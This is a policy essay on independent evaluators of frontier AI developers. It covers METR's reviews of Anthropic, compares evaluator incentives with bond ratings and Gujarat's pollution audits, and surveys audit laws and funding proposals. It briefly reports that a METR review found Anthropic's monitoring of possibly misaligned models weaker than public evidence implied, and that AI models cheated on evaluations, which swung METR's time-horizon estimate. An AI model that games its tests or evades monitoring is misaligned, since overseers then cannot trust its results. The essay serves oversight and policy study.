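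Anthropic's record with METR is the best reply to this objection. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, first for a long study that began in August and then for the embedded team, whereas a company that wanted a flattering evaluator would have chosen a different one.

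But in its October and November reviews, METR's main conclusions about current risk agreed with Anthropic's, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep an embedded evaluator that tells the public a model is too dangerous to release. Ending the arrangement would also hurt Anthropic more now than in a few years, when public attention may have moved on.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends several terms that would make it harder for an arrangement to end quietly. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, so readers would notice if the reports stopped. A senior employee of the developer would be responsible for answering the findings. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the board or, at Anthropic, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company. In the longer term, the most serious concerns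 would go to a government. Anthropic has promised some of these terms, including an ongoing arrangement and narrow redactions.

### What the evaluators have published

METR has supplied most of the published findings so far. Its first review after the October announcement appeared five days later, but was done under an older agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

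Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

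Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes after feedback from the company, but none to its conclusions. Anthropic had the power to stop this harsh review and let METR publish it, which is some evidence of good faith. The review is also a good reason to let outsiders read internal reports, because anyone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

On 5 November METR published a second review, on the risks from automated research, and a much longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. For both, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's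 early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to recognise that AI is speeding up its research to a worrying degree.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the longer study estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

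Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a large part of the evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded programme, so it isn't a test of the new team's terms.

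METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish's explanation is plausible. Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion and removed the technical evidence for it, whereas a company hiding bad news would have wanted to remove the conclusion. But the conclusion could also have helped Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, because investors may like to hear that its research is moving twice as fast.

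The October review needed no redactions, while the November study, which drew on far more confidential data, needed many. An evaluator with deeper access can learn more but can publish a smaller share of what it learns. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement, so its funding and personal ties matter more. If Accenture had published the same conclusion with the same evidence redacted, readers would have had to wonder whether its business with Anthropic had influenced that conclusion.

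### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when Anthropic announced METR's team, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI's November agreements are narrower and restrict which employees evaluators may speak to, while Anthropic tells its staff to treat METR's team almost as colleagues. The two companies have similar rules on redaction, at least for their most trusted evaluators. OpenAI named more specialist evaluators than Anthropic did, and it named no consulting firm that does a large business selling OpenAI's products.

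Other developers have offered less. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have supported embedded evaluation in general terms. Nadella also warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI oversight.

METR's small staff makes that warning more pressing. If Google, Meta and OpenAI followed Anthropic and each took six METR employees, the four companies would need 24 of its roughly 35 staff. If they also insisted on the ban on working for two developers at once, METR could not share people between them. It would then have to abandon much of its other research or turn down some developers, who could hire Accenture instead.

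## What changed when the payer changed: bond ratings and pollution audits

Accenture would lose fees if Anthropic ended their arrangement, and METR would lose access. There are too few AI cases to measure how much that prospect affects what evaluators write. Credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have faced the same pressure for decades, and economists have studied what happened when their payer changed.

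### A model of renewal pressure

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem and can either report it or write a false report that the developer will like. If V is the value of the evaluator's future business with that developer, after costs, and an unfavourable report lowers the chance of renewal by p, then honesty costs the evaluator pV on average. If d is the chance that someone catches a false report, and L is what the evaluator would then lose in fines, damages and lost work, then lying costs dL on average. Honest reporting is more profitable when dL is greater than pV.

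If an evaluator's future work for a developer is worth $4 million, and an unfavourable report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, honesty would cost the evaluator an expected $1.2 million. If lying has a 10% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost $6 million, lying would cost only an expected $0.6 million. Honesty would cost less than lying if the chance of exposure rose above 20%, if exposure cost more than $12 million, or if an unfavourable report cut the chance of renewal by less than 15 percentage points. Larger penalties work only up to a point, because a small firm can't lose more than it is worth.

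An evaluator that refuses fees still has a V, because it needs access to models. Suppose its donors would give $3 million less over the next few years if it could no longer test unreleased models. With the same p, an unfavourable report costs it $0.9 million on average. But its donors give money because they want accurate reports, and many would stop if it were proven to have lied, so L might be $15 million. Lying would then cost $1.5 million on average, so the evaluator would be better off financially if it reported honestly.

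The same evaluator might still be tempted to choose a milder word or leave out a detail, which outsiders are much less likely to notice. The table's last column assumes a 2% chance of exposure.

| | Paid evaluator, false report | Donor-funded evaluator, false report | Donor-funded evaluator, softened report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of future business or access (V) | $4m | $3m | $3m |
| Fall in chance of renewal (p) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
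| Average cost of honesty (pV) | $1.2m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Chance of exposure (d) | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Loss if exposed (L) | $6m | $15m | $15m |
| Average cost of dishonesty (dL) | $0.6m | $1.5m | $0.3m |
| Does honesty pay? | No | Yes | No |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles METR's account of its own work, in which worry about access affected drafting and redaction but not the findings.

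The model assumes evaluators care only about money and know the truth. Most care about other things too, which makes them more honest than the table suggests. But they are often unsure how serious a finding is, and can then settle on the convenient interpretation without feeling dishonest.

### Bond ratings after 1974

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell subscriptions to investors. In the 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead, partly because cheap photocopying let investors read ratings they had not paid for, according to Financial History (2015).

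Moody's switched from charging investors to charging borrowers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which followed in July 1974. In between, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with one paid by the borrower and the other by investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period to measure the effect of the payer, comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. If the economy had improved, both agencies' ratings would have risen together, and the difference between them would have stayed the same.

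Before July 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category and the rest had not changed. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this cut the borrower's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

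S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality. The model would predict this, because higher fees mean a larger V and borrowers with weaker credit have more reason to push for a better rating.

The comparison can't show which agency was right, though. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) makes this case, and argues that a contract with the borrower gives an agency private information it would not otherwise see. It found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once borrowers paid them. Where they were more optimistic than investor-paid agencies, the borrowers went on to make higher profits.

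This is the most serious challenge to the idea that clients' money corrupts ratings, because it tests accuracy directly. Weaker borrowers may also have had the most to explain in private, so one part of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found could reflect either clients' money or better information. The link with fees is harder to explain with better information alone.

AI evaluators also learn more when they work closely with a developer, as METR and Apollo Research did when OpenAI let them read its models' reasoning. But METR didn't charge a fee, so an evaluator can get this access without the developer paying for it. Bond agencies paid by investors might have gotten similar access if borrowers had been willing to share their financial records.

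### Can reputation and the law keep paid evaluators honest?

Rating agencies need to be trusted to sell their ratings, so concern for reputation may outweigh the wish to please a client. Covitz and Harrison (2004) examined this in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, using about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If an agency delays a downgrade to protect a client, investors have more time to discover the problem themselves, so they measured how far the bond market had anticipated each downgrade. They concluded that reputation was the stronger influence.

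Accounting offers similar evidence. Shareholders in some countries can sue an auditor who misses a fraud, so it is hard to tell whether auditors there are protecting their reputations or avoiding lawsuits. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, therefore studied Germany, where the law had long protected auditors from such claims. After a widely publicised accounting scandal at ComROAD, a KPMG client, more clients than usual dropped KPMG. Weber and colleagues took this as evidence that reputation helps keep audits honest. The clients who left were mostly small, recently listed companies like ComROAD, so KPMG probably kept most of its big accounts, and the scandal may have cost it fairly little.

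More recent evidence on ratings is less encouraging. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. If S&P had cut Disney's rating from A+ to A, the interest rate would have stayed the same, but a cut from A to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its clients' interests would have been equally willing to make either cut.

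The agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26% below the average. The reluctance was strongest when the agency's own rating set the interest rate, especially for clients that could bring it more profit. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, so the result doesn't depend on which companies choose loans with rates tied to ratings. They found the same bias among companies hit by a collapse in commodity prices, whose troubles the agencies could hardly have missed.

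These findings don't necessarily contradict Covitz and Harrison. Reputation could explain most of what agencies do while fees still delay the downgrades that hurt clients most. The two studies also cover different periods. Herpfer and Maturana used data from 2001 to 2016.

Their data include the years in which the US government punished S&P and Moody's, which it had accused of inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015, and both agencies renewed their commitment to accurate ratings (Lucas, 2023, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*). Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias in corporate loans weakened afterwards. In the model's terms, L was large but d probably stayed close to zero, because proving that an agency should have downgraded one company a few months earlier is very hard.

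The banks that made the loans protected themselves by charging more when a downgrade would be expensive, with interest margins about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in that cost. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and sold them faster. The funds that bought them later did not demand the same extra return, so the least informed investors probably bore most of the harm. Readers of AI evaluations also differ in how well informed they are. A rival developer can judge how much a polite phrase in a report conceals, but a hospital choosing a model usually can't.

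Competition can make ratings better or worse. According to Herpfer and Maturana, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, won more business. A borrower with more agencies to choose from can leave a strict one more easily, which raises p. But Han Xia found in 2014 that an agency that investors pay can improve the ratings of agencies that borrowers pay, since anyone can compare the two sets of ratings. METR could have the same effect on Accenture if both tested the same model and published the results.

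### Removing the pressure doesn't supply the skill

Lucas argues that S&P's ratings would have been poor whoever paid for them. From July 2007 to June 2009 almost nobody issued new bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), so S&P had no new fees to win in that market. It also had a reputation to repair. In July 2008 analysts at the bank UBS listed 257 of these bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade, the range for borrowers that should be able to repay.

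Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts no longer had the skill to rate the bonds correctly, after decades in which the company could make money without it. S&P may have had other reasons to move slowly, such as embarrassment about its earlier ratings or a wish to stay on good terms with banks that bought ratings of other products. Lucas also seems to have helped write some of the UBS forecasts used to measure S&P's mistakes.

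Even so, changing who pays can remove an evaluator's reason to please the developer without making the evaluator better at its work. An AI evaluator that can't get a model to show its full ability will honestly report a reassuring result.

Lucas would make rating agencies earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who have a reason to want it to be accurate. AI evaluators could similarly sell tests to banks or hospitals that use the models. Those customers would probably care more about mistakes and data leaks than about biological weapons, so this would pay for some kinds of evaluation and not others.

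### The Gujarat experiment

The studies of ratings observed changes that the agencies had chosen themselves. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change how auditors were hired and paid, and chose by lottery which factories the change applied to.

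Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules for auditors were strict. They needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

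The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

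Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings in both groups, so the economists could compare the auditors' figures with an independent measurement. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

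| Factories | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the table shows.

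About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit were therefore unlikely to be severely punished even if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

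The size of the estimated fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations. The economists thought the extreme readings were real, because other samples from the same factories were also high.

### Which parts of the package worked

All the reformed factories got every part of the reform, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The economists thought 473 factories were too few to test the parts separately. The table lists what each part changed in the model of renewal pressure and any separate evidence for it.

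| Part of the package | Change in the model | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | p falls to about zero, because the factory can't replace the auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The factory can no longer vary the fee to get a better report | None |
| Repeat readings | d rises | Tentative: auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a repeat reading at one of their factories |
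| Bonus for accuracy | L rises, because a false report lowers the fee | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

The evidence on the bonus is suggestive but not experimental, because every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time. Something else that changed between the two years could have caused the jump.

The experiment does rule out the explanations that better auditors joined the new system or that firms reported more truthfully because they had more money. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed factories. This is also evidence against the view of Max Bazerman and others that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients find impartiality psychologically impossible, since the same firms were more impartial when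 they had a financial incentive to be.

The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. Without random assignment, a factory can look for a lenient auditor no matter who pays. Higher fees without repeat readings would let auditors keep the extra money and continue inventing figures. An assigned auditor who receives less than the work costs will skip the measurements. These points come from economic reasoning rather than findings, but they are a reason to doubt that a central pool alone would have achieved much.

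Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and had benefits of $7,300. But it lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether factories would have agreed to pay into one.

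In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under the old system, perhaps because a few factories wanted reports that the regulator would believe. But this incentive was not enough to make most auditors honest.

In 2013 the economists knew of no market in which a reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. India has since moved toward such a reform with its national audit rules of August 2025, which include provisions for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could still damage auditors' credibility.

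### Where AI evaluation differs

A large rating agency has so many clients that it can risk annoying most of them. An evaluator of the most advanced AI models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so each one resembles the profitable borrowers for whom Herpfer and Maturana found the strongest bias. If developers talk to one another, an evaluator that publishes an unfavourable report on one could also lose work from the others.

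But because evaluators are scarce, a developer that drops a strict one will struggle to find another that the public trusts, which keeps p low. This may be part of why Anthropic gave METR more access after harsh reviews. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage, but if developers still did the choosing, they could shop for lenient ones, as borrowers may have done once Fitch grew.

Random assignment is also harder with few AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they did much the same work. A lottery among AI evaluators could assign a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability, or give METR more work than its small staff could handle.

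Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. AI evaluators have no such agreed measure. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and a second team could honestly have reached either. Repeating a test would expose invented results, but it wouldn't catch an evaluator that always chose the more convenient method. Evaluators could reduce this problem by committing to their methods before they see any results.

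Defaults eventually show which bond ratings were wrong, but an AI model may be off the market before anyone discovers that its evaluation was too generous. If nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was right or lucky. The direction of bias is also harder to predict in AI evaluations, because a developer may want a high score for programming and a low one for making weapons, whereas borrowers always want a higher rating.

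Much of the evidence is secret, which makes d even smaller. A checker repeating METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving would need the internal data that Anthropic redacted. Each additional checker could leak information, so developers have a legitimate reason to resist repeat checks, which did the most to expose false reports in Gujarat.

L is also small, at least in the courts, so for now an evaluator that slants a report mainly risks its reputation. Investors who lose money on a bond know which agency rated it, but someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyber-attack would find it very hard to show that a more careful evaluation would have prevented the attack. Evaluators also often tell readers not to treat their reports as formal oversight. Greater liability might make evaluators more careful, but it could also drive out the small non-profits and leave the work to large firms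 that can bear the risk.

Pooled funds, which some people have proposed for AI evaluators, would remove fees from V but leave access in it. Auditors in Gujarat did not have this problem because the law required factories to submit an audit or risk closure or the loss of their water and electricity, though about three in ten still submitted nothing in a given year. AI developers who turn an evaluator away usually face no penalty, whoever pays for the visit. The cleaner water in Gujarat also depended on a regulator willing to punish the worst polluters. Without that enforcement, honest reports would have given the factories little reason to change.

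## Laws that require outside evaluation, and proposals for a common fund

From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to accept at least one outside auditor. California has written rules for evaluators, Congress is considering a stricter national system, and most leading developers have promised outside evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. In all of these, the developer normally chooses its evaluator and usually pays it, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there.

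| Law, bill or code | Who must have an outside evaluation | Who chooses and pays | Who approves evaluators | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500m a year | Developer | Nobody | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whoever wants an evaluation | A state agency, if the evaluator applies | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The audited company, usually | The same agency keeps a compulsory register | 2029 |
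| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn over three years | Developer | Nobody | A year after the bill becomes law |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluator | Developers with revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn over three years | Developer chooses; the bill doesn't specify who pays | A new office in the Commerce Department | A year after the first suitable licence |
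| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Developer chooses; the Code doesn't specify who pays | Nobody | Enforcement began in August 2026 |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework that describes how it finds and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

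Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check that it has met these requirements and done what it promised in its framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer could pass by promising little on each required topic and keeping those promises. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR addressed the harder question of whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions about risk.

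Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term presumably covers owning shares, and it can't cover the audit fee. It is unclear whether the rule would bar a firm like Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's models, from auditing Anthropic.

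The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials have a right to see the report, but also with redactions, so perhaps only the auditor and the developer will read it in full.

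Auditors need no licence, and no public body can bar a bad one from practising. They must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist." Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research ties to developers. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession grew.

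They also argue that the Act forbids those research ties. That seems too strong, because the Act mentions only financial interests. METR takes no fees from developers and owns no shares in them, so it could probably qualify, though its free use of their models might raise a question.

A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and a thorough audit could cost more than the first fine. A developer would probably worry less about the fine than about openly breaking a safety law that, according to the same column, both Anthropic and OpenAI had supported.

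### California

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI risks. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

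An IVO can accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Its operations and management must be independent of that company, and it must report changes in its funding every year. The agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will need their technical knowledge, but those engineers will help write the criteria for the people who check their employers.

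No company has to hire an IVO. An earlier version of the bill would have rewarded developers for doing so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. Connecticut's pilot, which can approve up to five IVOs, still offers verified companies some "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

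A legal shield would persuade more developers to buy evaluations, but it would also make lenient evaluators much more valuable to them. As long as developers choose their own evaluators, California was probably right to drop the shield.

Under the second law, AB 1405, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit from January 2029 must first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measures a model's hacking ability would probably not have to register.

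AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the American laws. Auditors can't review their own work, or take on a client if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. A person who held a relevant job at the audited company must wait 12 months before working on its audit. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way.

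If auditors break the rules, the agency can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem. It must also set up a way for the public to report misconduct. Accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Registration could be expensive for small bodies. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors shared even the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would be a much greater burden for a small non-profit than for Accenture. The state may cover part of the cost from its own budget.

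Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards later audit requirements. If so, California is approving evaluators before it requires anyone to use them. Illinois has required audits but has not approved any auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would need a yearly audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. The largest would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their safety measures were good enough as well as whether they had followed them.

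A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, due within 180 days.

An IVO would have a legal right of access to documents, systems and staff, and a developer that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't negotiate changes before the government saw it. If officials thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the under secretary could review it. METR and Apollo Research have had to bargain for much weaker versions of these terms.

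The bill would also change the incentives in the model of renewal pressure. The under secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, which would make a false report more likely to be exposed. Exposure could also do more harm to an IVO, which could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Few small IVOs could afford the risk of such lawsuits without this protection, though it would also leave careless ones with less to fear from exposure.

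Evaluators would find it hard to apply the bill's safety standard. A developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO that wanted to please its client could take an optimistic view of the benefits, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. The section on IVOs also doesn't prohibit a developer from replacing a strict one, although regulations could.

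The timetable is another weakness, because the duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the under secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If no one got a licence, the duty would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the only basis for the office responsible for all these tasks is a single line in the bill's definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the office's head, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department fired a director of its AI testing centre within days.

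The bill would also override state laws that impose similar duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the Illinois law among them. California's two new laws regulate evaluators rather than developers, so the bill might not override them.

### Europe's Code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

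Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent external evaluators test those models for the severe risks the Code covers. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

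The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's SB 813 has very similar wording but leaves out "financial". A single fee needn't create dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail the Code's test and could still pass SB 813's.

No one licenses evaluators under the Code, but the European AI Office can question a developer's choice of evaluator, evaluate models itself, or appoint its own experts. That gives Europe the clearest power to send in an evaluator the developer didn't choose.

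In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies promised independent assessments on terms they settle themselves, but no such power backs the accord. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that endorsing self-regulation of this kind risks devaluing IVOs. The accord may have encouraged OpenAI to appoint its four assessors, but it does not legally bind a company that loses interest.

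### The AI Assessment Fund

A common fund would take the routine choice of evaluator away from developers. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading AI companies would pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and donors could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie suggested 0.05%, then about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies.

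An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who was qualified, assign assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with a single company would move on after a set period, as auditors of British listed companies must. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and the fund would need a way to punish companies that retaliated.

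If five companies each paid $10 million to $50 million, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million a year. At METR's 2024 cost of about $400,000 per employee, that would pay for 125 to 625 people. The fund could therefore support most of today's small field, and at the upper end it would have trouble finding enough people to hire.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the shares, because some developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Rent usually isn't capital spending, so a developer that rented $20 billion of computing could owe less than a rival that spent $5 billion on data centres. The FRONTIER Act uses a better measure to decide which companies it covers, counting all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however accountants classify it.

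The larger problem is that no law requires companies to pay into the proposed fund, so a company could stop paying after an unwelcome report. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cited the AI Safety Fund's independent management as a precedent, but the forum had just taken over the management itself.

*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes a compulsory fund. Its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they might gain from one. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any part in governing the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. The fund would have five accounts:

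- core verification
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents
- shared methods and new entrants
- public reporting
- administration

Companies would pay on a sliding scale based on how much work their models were likely to need. That seems fairer than charging a share of spending, but unlike that approach, it would give developers a reason to describe a major update as a minor one.

Under the proposal, an arbitration authority would also make binding decisions when a developer and an evaluator disagreed about what the evaluator needed to see. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass simply by withholding information.

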